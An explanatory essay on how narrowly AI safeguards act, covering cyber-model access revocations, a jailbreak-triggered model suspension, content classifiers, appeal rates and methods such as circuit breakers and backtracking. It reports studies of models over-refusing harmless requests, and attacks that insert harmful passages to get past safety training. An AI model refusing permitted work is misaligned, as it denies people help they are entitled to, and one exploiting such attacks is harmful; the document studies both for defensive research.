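OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* sets out rules that follow the logic of the example closely. They cover GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, two models for security work, when other organisations connect to them from their own software. One such organisation may have thousands of users of its own. OpenAI's systems look for suspicious activity, and if it passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to these models. What happens next depends on whether the organisation labels each request with a code for the user who sent it:

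- Without these codes, the whole organisation may lose access.
- With them, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings.

The restriction lasts seven days. Anyone who thinks it is a mistake and needs access sooner can contact OpenAI's support staff, although the rules set no deadline for a reply. A security firm with 300 analysts would lose 2,100 analyst-days of access if OpenAI wrongly restricted the whole organisation, compared with seven if it cut off one analyst. The firm can limit the loss to one analyst by adding the codes in advance, so whether OpenAI can identify the offender depends partly on the customer.

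Even with the codes, the block is wider than it has to be, because the user loses the model for every purpose, including requests that nobody would object to. OpenAI also blocks single requests, but the rules describe this only for organisations whose data it has agreed not to retain. The thresholds apply to those organisations too, so they can face both kinds of block.

A provider that can't identify the people a rule covers may have to apply it to everyone, as happened when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a reported jailbreak. On 12 June 2026, three days after the models came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. But it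 took effect immediately, and according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It therefore suspended both models for everyone and left its other models running.

Knowing where users were would not have solved the problem, because the order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it could not separate them from everyone else. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. Such controls would allow a narrower response next time, but would require checking the identity documents of people the order never targeted.

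The government approved the return of Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. The 26 June approval used a list of organisations that Anthropic could apply, instead of each user's nationality, which it had no way to check. The final restriction applied to content instead of people, with the new classifier blocking the reported jailbreak. This was far narrower than withdrawing the model, but Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would wrongly flag more requests during routine coding and debugging.

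The episode supports the claim about identification, but time mattered as well as information. Anthropic had no way to check nationality immediately, whereas a company with several weeks' notice might have verified some of its customers and kept serving them. A safeguard that must take effect immediately may have to start broad and become narrower as the provider learns more.

### Deciding what counts as offending

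Blocking only the offending content requires defining it. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published the definition its cybersecurity classifiers use. It has four categories, two of which cover "dual use" work, meaning work that can serve attackers or defenders.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Aim to block everything |
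| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a client's systems to test them, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Aim to allow everything |

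Prohibited uses differ from other uses in how much more they help attackers than defenders. Defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, but Anthropic blocks them because they can do so much harm and appear so often in real attacks. Some false positives therefore follow from the definition itself.

In high-risk work, a hired tester and a criminal may send the same request. According to Anthropic, the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A classifier given only the text can't distinguish the two, so it blocks both. The limit on identification therefore applies to content filters too, whenever the harm depends on who is asking.

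The definition also depends on what other models can do. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that no widely available model could find, but to let it find the others, because defenders need to fix them. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Help finding it would have been very useful to an attacker that month, but is useless to one today because every scanner detects it. A filter with fixed rules would become too broad as other tools catch up, even if it applied its original standard perfectly.

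Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked and narrowed the block later. It explains that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. Blocking one topic was the narrower choice because people who weren't asking about biology could use the model in the meantime.

The company then rewrote the classifier's constitution, the set of rules for what content is allowed or blocked, and described harmless uses in detail. It asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In August 2026, about two months after the launch, it reported that in its tests the new version cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, a fallback being when a weaker model answers instead. Users could now get Fable 5's help with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, and doctors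 and nurses could get more help with clinical tasks.

An 85% cut leaves 15 fallbacks for every 100 before, but, like a low false positive rate, it means little without the miss rate. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it doesn't give a miss rate for either version. The detailed rewriting makes a real improvement plausible, but the published figures can't rule out that the classifier now misses slightly more.

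Even with better rules, Fable 5 passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so it remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program addresses this by identifying professionals in the field and giving them access to models with more permissive biology safeguards. When a classifier can't separate two requests by their text, a provider that wants to block fewer harmless requests without missing more harmful ones has to learn something about who is asking.

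### Harm in combination

Minimal scope is hardest to apply when no single piece of content is harmful. Suppose a user asks on three different days when the guards at a warehouse change shifts, which door delivery drivers use, and how a common alarm reports a fault. Each question could come from a new employee, but together they look like preparation for a burglary. A safeguard that checks each request separately will allow all three.

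To detect the pattern, the safeguard has to inspect at least the full span of the pieces, which here means several days of one person's requests, or of both people's requests if two people share the questions. Anthropic's draft scale for rating ways around its safeguards also accounts for combinations, since a finding can receive a higher rating if it links with other open findings and the combined risk is materially worse.

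The effect doesn't always have to widen as much. If the burglary depends on all three answers, withholding the third is enough, and the user keeps the rest of the service. This works only if the safeguard detects the pattern before the third answer is given and the user can't easily find that answer elsewhere. Otherwise, blocking one answer achieves little, and the provider has to consider restricting the user.

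OpenAI's thresholds for its cyber models lead to this wider kind of restriction. Accumulated suspicious activity triggers them, so OpenAI can restrict a user without deciding that any one request was unacceptable. That is reasonable if the pattern is the problem, but it makes a mistake harder to contest than the refusal of a single question, because the user may not know what to explain.

### Ending one conversation

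Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end a conversation, partly out of concern for the models' possible welfare. According to Tech.co's *Claude AI Can Now Terminate Dangerous Interactions*, Claude may do this only in rare, extreme cases of persistent abuse, as a last resort after attempts to redirect the conversation have failed. Anthropic also told Claude not to end a conversation when users might be about to harm themselves or others, presumably because doing so could cut off help.

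The effect is very narrow. As Anthropic describes it, the user is permanently blocked from sending new messages in the original thread, but other conversations continue as before and the user can start a new one immediately. The user can also edit an earlier message in the closed conversation and continue from there, an option Anthropic added so that people would not lose long conversations that matter to them.

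Closing a conversation can end an abusive exchange with little downside for anyone, but it would do little to withhold dangerous information, because the user could ask again a minute later in a new conversation. How narrow a safeguard can be depends on what it must stop. A safeguard meant to withhold dangerous information has to cover every route to the answer, including later conversations.

### How often appeals succeed

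Appeals give some evidence about how often narrow and broad measures are mistaken, although most of it comes from social media. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed to them. That total combines measures against content with measures against accounts. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) separates the two for the first half of 2025. Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers appeals against locked accounts in the second half of 2025, and Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) covers appeals against bans from its AI services in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's figures for the preceding six months allow a comparison.

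| Measure | Appeals | Reversals | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook removes content | 2,253,559 | 786,034 | 35% |
| Facebook closes an account | 3,802,328 | 861,537 | 23% |
| Facebook or Instagram closes part of a service | 122,703 | 75,490 | 62% |
| Snap locks an account | 471,892 | 31,951 | 7% |
| Anthropic bans an account, July–December 2025 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| Anthropic bans an account, January–June 2026 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

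On Facebook, appeals against closed accounts succeeded less often than appeals against removed content. The difference was similar at Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that hears disputes between users and platforms under EU law. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it overturned 52% of the nearly 600 content removals it could review, but only 35% of the account suspensions.

This is weak evidence that decisions about accounts are more accurate. The Appeals Centre reviewed fewer than 150 suspensions out of more than 5,000 eligible requests, because platforms seldom sent the content that had led to the suspension. The table also shows no simple trend from narrow to broad, since the measure with the highest share of reversals, closing part of a service, lies between the other two Facebook measures in scope. Reversal rates also differ greatly between companies. Kieran Maynard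 calculates in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* that in the second half of 2025 YouTube reversed 9.6% of the decisions that users appealed, while the online shop SHEIN reversed 93.5%.

Even if the lower share for accounts reflects greater accuracy, closing accounts, the broader measure, could still do more harm. Going by the reversals, removals were wrong about one and a half times as often as account closures among the Facebook decisions that users appealed. Closures therefore do more damage per appealed decision if a wrongful closure harms a user more than about one and a half times as much as a wrongful removal. The harm is probably far greater than that, since the user loses access to every post and contact at once.

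Rulings by outside bodies need particular care. In about 72% of its decisions, the Appeals Centre never saw the content and ruled for the user by default. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, describes the same problem at User Rights, a similar body in Berlin. There, missing information decided 66% of disputes over restricted content where the platform should have supplied the material, nearly all in the user's favour. These rulings are not binding, and winning one often changes little for the user. Across all its cases, User Rights found that the outcome matched its recommendation nearly 90% of the time at TikTok but only around 13% at Meta's platforms.

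A platform's own reversals don't give its error rate either, because most people never appeal. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 of those bans on appeal, about 0.4%. If it judged every appeal correctly and nobody else had a valid complaint, the error rate is 0.4%. If unappealed bans were mistaken as often as appealed ones, the rate would be about 11%, or 1.2 million accounts. The figures alone are consistent with any rate from 0.4% to about 97%. They also include bans for using Claude from an unsupported country, which have nothing to do with harmful content.

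To learn its real error rate, a company would have to review a random sample of its decisions, including those nobody contested. Meta says it regularly audits such samples. But the accuracy figure in its EU report is the share of automated decisions it later reversed, which was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. Meta notes that not every reversal corrects an error and that some errors are never reversed.

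## Stopping harmful text while it is being written

An appeal can correct a safeguard's mistake only after the user has lost something. A developer can intervene earlier and more narrowly, within a single answer, because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on those before it, so a model that has begun a harmful answer tends to continue it. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) points out that attackers exploit this tendency to get past safety training.

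A separate classifier can halt a model's output, but developers can also train the model to stop or to retract what it has written. Four methods of this kind differ mainly in how much harmless text they discard along with the harmful part.

Suppose a user asks for a guide for new managers, which should run to 1,000 tokens. The first 800 are sound. The model then writes a 25-token sentence that insults women, where an ordinary sentence of the same length belongs. If each method works as intended and acts as soon as the sentence ends, the results are roughly these:

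| Method | What it destroys | What the user has afterwards | Tokens the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Everything still to come | 800 sound tokens, then gibberish or nothing | Depends on when the text stops |
| Reset | All 825 tokens so far | A new answer, either a full guide or a refusal | 1,826 for a full guide |
| BSAFE | The bad sentence | The guide with a substitute sentence | 1,052 |
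| Backtracking feedback | The last 25 tokens | The guide with a fresh continuation | 1,027 |

The last two methods give the user nearly the same result. BSAFE takes slightly more compute because the model has to copy out the bad sentence before replacing it.

### Circuit breakers in a language model

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse but leaves its harmful abilities intact, so an attacker who gets past the refusal can use them. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) used a technique they called representation rerouting to try to disrupt the internal states that produce harmful text, whatever prompt led to them.

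The training uses two sets of examples. The circuit breaker set contains harmful text. The retain set contains ordinary conversations, harmless prompts that sound dangerous and, for one of the models, proper refusals. Let h(x) be the original model's internal state for a text x, and h′(x) the state of the model in training. Each state is a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow. For harmful text, the training tries to reduce

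Lₛ = max(cos(h(x), h′(x)), 0).

The cosine is 1 if the two arrows point the same way, 0.5 if they are 60 degrees apart and 0 if they are at right angles. Because negative values count as zero, the training has no reason to push the arrow beyond a right angle. For harmless text, it tries to reduce the distance between the old state and the new one:

Lᵣ = ‖h(x) − h′(x)‖.

The full loss at step t of T combines the two, with α setting the overall strength:

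L = α(1 − t/2T)Lₛ + α(t/2T)Lᵣ.

At the start of training, almost all the weight is on disrupting harmful states. Halfway through, the ratio is three to one, and by the end the two terms have equal weight. The training took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one processor.

The second term expresses minimal scope as a formula by penalising any change to harmless text. But it can protect only the kinds of harmless text represented in the retain set.

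Zou and colleagues tested the models on plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. On average, Llama 3 8B complied with 38.1% of harmful requests before the training and 3.8% after it. Mistral 7B's rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8%. In a test of agents, the Llama model's rate of harmful actions under the stronger attack fell from 82% to 14%.

A developer can also choose which subjects to target through the circuit breaker set. A model trained only on cybercrime examples complied with 4.4% of cybercrime requests under attack, but with between 28% and 80% of requests in the other five categories. This is useful when cybercrime is the only concern, but dangerous if the developer expected general protection.

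When the breaker fires, the user may see a normal opening followed by meaningless characters, or an answer that stops partway. The model doesn't explain what happened or return to the part of the question it could have answered. However, *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025) reports that its method, a later one of the same family, produced garbled output for only three of 320 harmful prompts on Llama 3.

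Zou and colleagues suggest that a probe could detect the disruption in the model's internal states, stop the text and display a message. The application could then offer an alternative. Without the probe, the user has to guess whether the model is broken or the request was unacceptable.

The user can still send another message, but Zou and colleagues focused on single-turn conversations, so their results don't show how well a longer conversation would recover. The method also lacks the half-open state of a software circuit breaker, in which a trial call can restore service. The user has no way to reset anything, though the developer can go back to the original model.

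A probe can also replace rerouting. Zou and colleagues trained one to halt the answer and substitute a refusal, and set it to refuse harmless requests about as often as the rerouted model did. Across five of the tests, the best probe cut Llama 3's compliance with harmful requests from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for rerouting. The probe leaves the model unchanged, so an operator can switch it off or adjust its threshold at once. That advantage may be worth a few percentage points of extra compliance, although the attackers in these tests didn't know about the probe or try to evade it.

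### Damage to harmless answers

The rerouted models kept almost all their ability on standard tests of school subjects and ordinary tasks. But these tests contain few harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, and an imprecise safeguard would damage the model's answers to those questions.

Zou and colleagues checked for wrongful refusals using 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Llama 3's refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. They noted that Claude 3 Opus, a leading model at the time, refused 20.6% of the requests.

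The online commenter tbenthompson, who had helped write a critique of the method, got similar results on WildChat but very different ones on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts designed to provoke wrongful refusals. The rerouted model refused 38.5% of the OR-Bench prompts, compared with 4% for the original Llama 3 and 9% for Claude 3 Opus. The results differ because many refusals on WildChat have little to do with danger. For example, Claude declined to write stories about copyrighted characters.

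The individual cases reveal more than the averages. A user who could barely breathe because of Covid asked for help getting treatment "without breaking the law", and the rerouted model refused. It also refused to respond properly to someone who mentioned that a neighbour dealt drugs, while the original model expressed sympathy. tbenthompson concluded that the model had started reacting to alarming words instead of judging the whole request.

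Some of the improvement against attacks may come from the model refusing more requests, which is the easiest way to make a model harder to attack. Even so, tbenthompson considered circuit breakers a major step forward.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, found the same problem when they retrained circuit breakers to resist attacks spread over several messages. The results for Llama 3 8B show how little the capability scores reveal:

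| Measure | Original model | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation score out of 10, Zou and colleagues | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Average of six knowledge and reasoning tests, Zou and colleagues | 68.8 | 68.3 |
| Refusals on WildChat, Zou and colleagues | 2.2% | 6.2% |
| Refusals on WildChat, tbenthompson | 5.5% | 9% |
| Refusals on OR-Bench, tbenthompson | 4% | 38.5% |
| Refusals on OR-Bench, Lu and colleagues | 8% | 36% |

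Counting refusals can miss the damage too. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models replied with gibberish to the hardest OR-Bench prompts, which are all harmless. With circuit breakers, Llama 3 did so 77.1% of the time and Mistral 22.1%. Llama 3's conversation score dropped by only 0.18, and its refusal rate on the same prompts fell by 48.6 percentage points, so refusals alone would have made it look much more helpful.

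Wertheizer and colleagues were promoting a rival method and the prompts were chosen to be difficult, so 77% is not an estimate of what an ordinary user would experience. But two other tests that used different prompts and counting methods also found heavy damage near the boundary. Zou and colleagues had included harmless prompts that sound dangerous in their retain set, but these evidently weren't enough to protect other prompts of that kind.

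### Drawing the boundary more exactly

Lu and colleagues trace the damage to the geometry of the internal states. The state for a harmless question about what methamphetamine does to the body lies close to the states for harmful questions about the drug, so training that pushes the harmful states away also moves the harmless one. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) uses maps of the states to show that wrongful refusals occur in the same region, near the border between harmless and harmful states, and corrects them using prompts from that region.

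Lu and colleagues added a third term to the loss. Rerouting moves most of the harmful states towards those of a refusal, so the new term pushes the refusal states to be orthogonal to those of harmless borderline questions. This cut Llama 3's refusals on OR-Bench from 36% to 8%, the same rate as the original model. The strongest of three attacks still succeeded 16.5% of the time, the same as with ordinary circuit breakers.

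So most of the wrongful refusals on that test added no protection. But the new boundary is still imprecise. On another set of harmless prompts, the original model refused 14%, the model with circuit breakers 52%, and the corrected one 29%.

A different approach is to intervene only when a detector fires. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a detector that triggers steering towards refusal. It initially fired on 78% of harmless prompts phrased like attacks, but on none of them after the researchers added difficult harmless examples to its training data. When the detector doesn't fire, the model's behaviour is unchanged. Circuit breakers can't guarantee this because they change the model for every request.

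Wertheizer and colleagues' own method eliminated gibberish on harmless prompts in all five models they tested. As a side effect, though, the model answered some harmful requests with fluent text that had no usable content, such as descriptions of an invented device. This may be a good way to frustrate an attacker, but a legitimate user would find it harder to recover from than a refusal, because they might not realise that a safeguard had acted.

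### Taking text back

Zhang and colleagues assumed that models will always begin some unsafe answers, and that recognising one after a few tokens may be easier than preventing it. They trained models to write a special reset marker after starting an unsafe answer. The software then gives the user only the text that follows the marker.

The model first trains on unsafe beginnings, each followed by the marker and a safe answer. It then trains on two kinds of answer pairs, in which one answer is preferred. In the first kind, the preferred answer abandons an unsafe beginning and the other continues it. In the second, the preferred answer is safe throughout, while the other abandons a safe beginning and then becomes unsafe.

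No training pair teaches the model not to replace one safe answer with another. Zhang and colleagues mention adding such pairs but didn't try it. Their Llama 3 model reset on about half of 1,033 prompts designed to test safety, although a comparable model without resets gave unsafe answers to only about 5% of them. A model that can start again may begin more answers badly, which could explain part of the gap, but some resets were clearly unnecessary, including one in which the model replaced a refusal with another refusal.

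Resets reduced unsafe answers from about 5% to 1.5% for Llama 3, and from about 11% to 6% for the smaller Gemma 2 2B. They also delayed the first useful word by about a second on these safety prompts. Making the marker slightly less likely removed most of the delay and kept safety at a similar level. In tests unrelated to safety, the models almost never reset.

A second's delay is trivial for a short answer, and a full restart makes sense if the request was harmful from the beginning. Restarting is much worse for a long document that is fine except for one passage. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pages of good code that contain one offensive comment.

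The method marks the offending passage, copies it out and writes a replacement, and then the answer continues. In one of the examples behind the training data, an answer about good leaders suddenly calls the leader "he". The correction rewrites the sentence with "they" and keeps everything else.

Each safety policy has its own pair of markers, so an operator can make corrections for one policy more or less frequent without retraining the model. For example, a medical researcher could switch off the rule against medical information but keep the rule against racist language. The safeguard is therefore narrow in subject as well as in length, and an operator can reverse the choice at any time.

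Sel and colleagues compared the methods on 100 answers in which an attacker had started a harmful passage partway through. Gemma 2 9B wrote a harmful continuation in 52% of cases with ordinary training, 45% with resets and 9% with BSAFE. The test is small and uses the kind of slip BSAFE was built to correct, but the gap between BSAFE and the other two methods is too large to be chance.

Researchers have since tried several variations on the idea:

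- *Sanitize Your Responses* (2025) uses a small internal monitor to interrupt the model, which then repairs the harmful passage and resumes.
- *Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025) has the model check its own partial answer at intervals and backtrack if necessary. Even a model without extensive safety training could distinguish harmful from harmless text fairly well.
- *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers models that fill in many positions of a text together. It blanks out unsafe positions and regenerates them, but checks only once, after the first block, so the check would miss a bad sentence that first appears later.
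- *Self-ReSET* (2026) teaches models that reason at length before answering to recover from unsafe reasoning.

### A price on needless deletion

*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) replaced BSAFE's copying with a shorter command. The model outputs the type of violation and a number X, and the software removes the last X tokens from what the user sees. The model then continues from there.

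They also found that the earlier method made the model's answers worse. When a stronger model judged answer quality, a model trained on BSAFE's data won only 28% of comparisons with an ordinary model. The original tests missed this because they measured mathematical ability, which hardly changed. For the new method, the researchers inserted harmful passages into good answers, so they already knew the right continuation. This brought the win rate back up to 49%.

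After this first stage, the model practises on its own answers while a critic, another language model, scores them:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe answer and deletes nothing | +1.0 |
| Deletes harmful text and continues safely, coherently and usefully | +1.0 |
| Deletes harmful text, but the result is unsafe, incoherent or useless | −0.2 |
| Deletes text that contained no violation | −0.5 |
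| Leaves harmful text in the answer | −1.0 |

The −0.5 writes minimal scope into the training. Suppose the model has just produced a passage that is harmful with probability p, and the rest of the answer is fine. If the passage is harmful, a successful deletion raises the reward from −1.0 to +1.0, a gain of 2. If it is harmless, deletion lowers the reward from +1.0 to −0.5, a loss of 1.5. Deleting is therefore worthwhile when

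2p > 1.5(1 − p),

which means when p is above about 43%. This is the same rule as for blocking an agent's action, with 2 as the harm prevented and 1.5 as the loss from a mistake. If the training rewarded every safe final answer equally, a needless deletion would cost nothing, and the model would have reason to delete at the slightest suspicion. If only half of its repairs succeeded, the threshold would rise to about 52%.

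The penalty for deleting only harmless text is 0.5, whether the model removes one sentence or three pages. The table also doesn't directly penalise a deletion that is too wide. If the model removes a bad sentence together with the ten good ones before it, the deleted text did contain a violation, so the model can still receive the full +1.0 as long as the critic finds the remaining answer useful. The examples from the first stage do show exactly how much to remove, but a reward that fell with each harmless token deleted would reflect minimal scope more faithfully.

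The method also depends on whether the critic can recognise harmless text. Sel and colleagues measured the critic's accuracy at about 98% on 100 examples. But they describe 43 of the examples as high-severity violations, 38 as medium and 19 as low, which accounts for all 100. The check therefore seems to have included no harmless answers, so it can't be used to estimate how often the critic would wrongly approve a deletion. The main results also omit the finished model's rate of needless deletions. The model's scores on four academic tests stayed the same, but similar scores had not revealed the damage from circuit breakers.

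### The methods compared

Sel and colleagues compared the new method with circuit breakers when an attacker inserted a harmful passage into the middle of an answer and when the user simply made a harmful request. The figures show how often Llama 3 8B, the largest Llama model in the test, produced harmful text.

| Training | Inserted passage | Plainly harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction training | 81% | 27% |
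| Reinforcement learning without deletion | 61% | 25% |
| Circuit breakers | 18% | 20% |
| Deletion, first stage only | 5% | 16% |
| Deletion with backtracking feedback | 3% | 1% |

Nearly all of the improvement on inserted passages comes from learning to delete, and practice with the critic adds little. On plainly harmful requests, the practice helps more than learning to delete.

After this practice, the model still relied on deletion when handling harmful requests. Its failure rate rose from 1% to 18% when the researchers prevented all deletions, and to 7% when they prevented only those in the middle of an answer. A less accurate critic, right 82% of the time on the same 100 examples, still produced models that failed on only 2% to 4% of harmful requests.

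Sel and colleagues were testing their own method, and circuit breakers did worse in their test than one would expect. On plain harmful requests, circuit breakers cut Llama 3's compliance from 12.4% to 1.2% in Zou and colleagues' test, but only from 27% to 20% in Sel and colleagues' test. The two tests used different requests, and researchers may tune a rival's method less carefully than their own. The new method's advantage on inserted passages is more convincing because it is large and appears in every model they tested, with failure rates of 3% to 7%, compared with 13% to 18% for circuit breakers.

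All four methods were tested on small models, with at most nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Leading models are far more capable, so they might be better at noticing their own mistakes, but also at writing harmful text that a critic misses.

### What the cut leaves behind

Because deletion can't undo what the user has already read, Sel and colleagues propose a small buffer that holds back the latest tokens. Their estimates of time saved imply a speed of roughly 25 tokens a second, so a buffer long enough to hold a 100-token passage would delay the text by about four seconds. With a shorter buffer, the user would see the start of the passage before it disappeared. A reset needs a longer delay, because the software can't safely show any of the answer while a reset is still possible.

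With both the reset marker and the newer deletion command, the deleted text also stays in the model's context, the text it takes into account when writing the next token. Zhang and colleagues think this can help, since it gives the model an example of what to avoid. But the passage is removed only from what the user sees, so the model is not in the same state as if it had never written it.

A cut can also damage the text around it, for example when a guide refers to "the second point above" and that point has been removed. *Beyond Truncation* (2026) offers some evidence from a different setting, in which software left out parts of harmless answers to save space. In a preplanned reading of 936 omissions, 59.4% lost content or damaged the form. A language model judge rated about nine in ten of the damaging omissions as recoverable.

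A stricter version of the software made far fewer cuts, and about 10% of those did damage. Cutting text to remove an insult is easier to justify than cutting it to save space, so these damage rates don't apply there. The judge's failure is more worrying, because backtracking feedback relies on a similar judgement to reward repaired answers for being coherent and useful.

### When one sentence isn't the problem

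Deletion works best when the request is harmless and the model makes a slip. *BSAFE* distinguishes this from a harmful request, where the aim is to withhold the help altogether. The manager's guide is still good without the insult. But if the model deletes the request for bank details from a letter designed to trick pensioners out of their savings, the letter is still fraudulent, and the fraudster can easily add the missing sentence.

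In one of the sample cases that Sel and colleagues gave their judge model, a user asks how to download films illegally, and a model replies with a list of services whose names it has blanked out. The redaction is narrow, but the reply is labelled a failure because it still explains how to download the films and so still serves a harmful purpose.

If the answer would still help with the harmful aim after the cut, the model should discard all of it, as the reset method does. The newer deletion command can also do this if X covers everything written so far, so a model doesn't need separate methods for slips and for harmful requests. But the model must judge what the answer is for, and a monitor that looks only at the latest sentence can't do that.

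Deleting only a few words can even make a text more harmful. Suppose a user asks for a leaflet blaming an ethnic minority for a rise in crime, and the model writes two pages of misleading statistics with one crude slur. Without the slur, the leaflet may persuade more people and pass more easily through other filters. The same edit would improve an honest report on crime that included the slur by mistake.

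The reverse mistake is to discard a whole response because its subject is alarming. If a nurse asks for a long explanation of overdoses, the model might write mostly about symptoms and treatment but add one sentence that would mainly help someone cause harm. Removing only that sentence preserves the explanation, while a reset could replace it with a refusal. However, a more precise cut won't resolve uncertainty about whether the user is a nurse or a poisoner.

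## Reducing service instead of refusing it

When a safeguard can't tell whether a request comes from a nurse or a poisoner, it can give a reduced answer instead of a full one or a refusal. The reduced answer still helps the nurse but is less useful to the poisoner. This is called graceful degradation, and a common form is falling back to a less capable model.

Suppose a chemistry student asks about a solvent, and the classifier can't decide whether the question is harmless. The service could respond in four ways:

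| Policy | What the student gets | What the student can see |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | The strong model's answer | Nothing unusual |
| Fail closed | No answer | The service blocked the request |
| Graceful degradation | A weaker model's answer | A label naming the weaker model |
| Secret degradation | A worse answer under the strong model's name | Nothing unusual |

The terms "failing open" and "failing closed" also describe what happens when the safeguard itself breaks down. For example, OpenAI tells developers that agents able to take sensitive cybersecurity actions should fail closed if nobody is available to review those actions.

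Labelled and secret degradation could give the student the same text. But a student who sees the label can check the answer elsewhere or ask someone else. Without the label, the student may trust a poor answer because a strong model seems to have written it. Anthropic apologised for using invisible safeguards that limited Fable 5's help with some AI development work. Willison (2026) believed they were the first invisible safeguards the company had announced.

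### Fallback in the Fable models

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes what happens in the company's own apps:

1. Classifiers check the request and everything else the model reads, including its memory, files and web search results. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a block.
2. If a classifier fires, the software reruns the request on an Opus model, from a less capable line of Claude models, in the same conversation.
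3. A notice explains the switch, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it.
4. The conversation stays on Opus.
5. The user can switch back to Fable at any time from the model menu.

Users can also turn automatic switching off. A blocked request then pauses the conversation, and the user decides whether to edit the request or send it to a weaker model. Opus has its own safeguards, so it may block the request too.

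At launch, Anthropic sent all flagged requests to Opus 4.8, which was then its next most capable model. It now chooses the weaker model by subject. Flagged requests to Fable 5.2 go to Opus 4.8 if they concern cybersecurity and to Opus 5 if they concern biology (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*). The Opus models have similar arrangements (Anthropic, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*).

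| Model the user chose | Flagged for cybersecurity | Flagged for biology |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 at launch | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Fable 5.2 | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 5 answers |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 5 answers |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 answers | No fallback |

Opus 5 can take the biology questions because, according to Anthropic, it is less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could lead to serious harm. Flagged cybersecurity requests go straight to Opus 4.8, because Opus 5 itself has to pass some cybersecurity requests down. This is graceful degradation in the strict sense, since the user loses only as much capability as the subject requires. Anthropic blocks some other requests outright instead of giving a weaker answer, such as attempts to extract the internal reasoning of Opus 5 or 5.5, which could help a competitor copy the model.

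The 55% drop in blocks from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 varied by subject. Pogorelec reports that blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If those two subjects accounted for nearly all the blocks, roughly three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were in cybersecurity. Programmers probably benefited more from the change than biologists did.

### Fallback in other companies' software

If a company builds Claude into its own product and doesn't set up fallback, a flagged request ends in a refusal. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that this refusal arrives as a successful response, so a company that monitors only for errors won't notice that its customers are getting no answers.

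A developer can let Anthropic choose the weaker model according to the subject, or name up to three models to try in order. Several details then determine how gracefully the service degrades:

- If the weaker model is overloaded, the user gets the original refusal. Fallback can therefore fail closed when demand is high, and developers have to reserve enough capacity on the weaker model.
- If Fable stops partway through an answer that the user is watching appear, the weaker model continues from the text already written. A marker shows where one model's text ends and the other's begins. If the user hasn't seen any text yet, the weaker model starts from scratch.
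- After a fallback, later requests in the same conversation go directly to the weaker model for about an hour. This saves running Fable on a conversation that it would probably block again.
- An agent that hands work to other agents must set up fallback for each of them. If the developer forgets one, its part of the job can end in a refusal while the rest continues.

### Why a block can come back

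A language model rereads the conversation each time it answers, and the classifiers check it again. Suppose a teacher uploads a 30-page course booklet containing one paragraph on how a toxin works and asks for help with the grammar. A classifier flags the paragraph, so Opus, rather than Fable, corrects the grammar. The teacher then switches back to Fable and asks for a quiz on volcanoes. Because the booklet is still in the conversation, the classifier may flag it again, even though the new request is unrelated to toxins.

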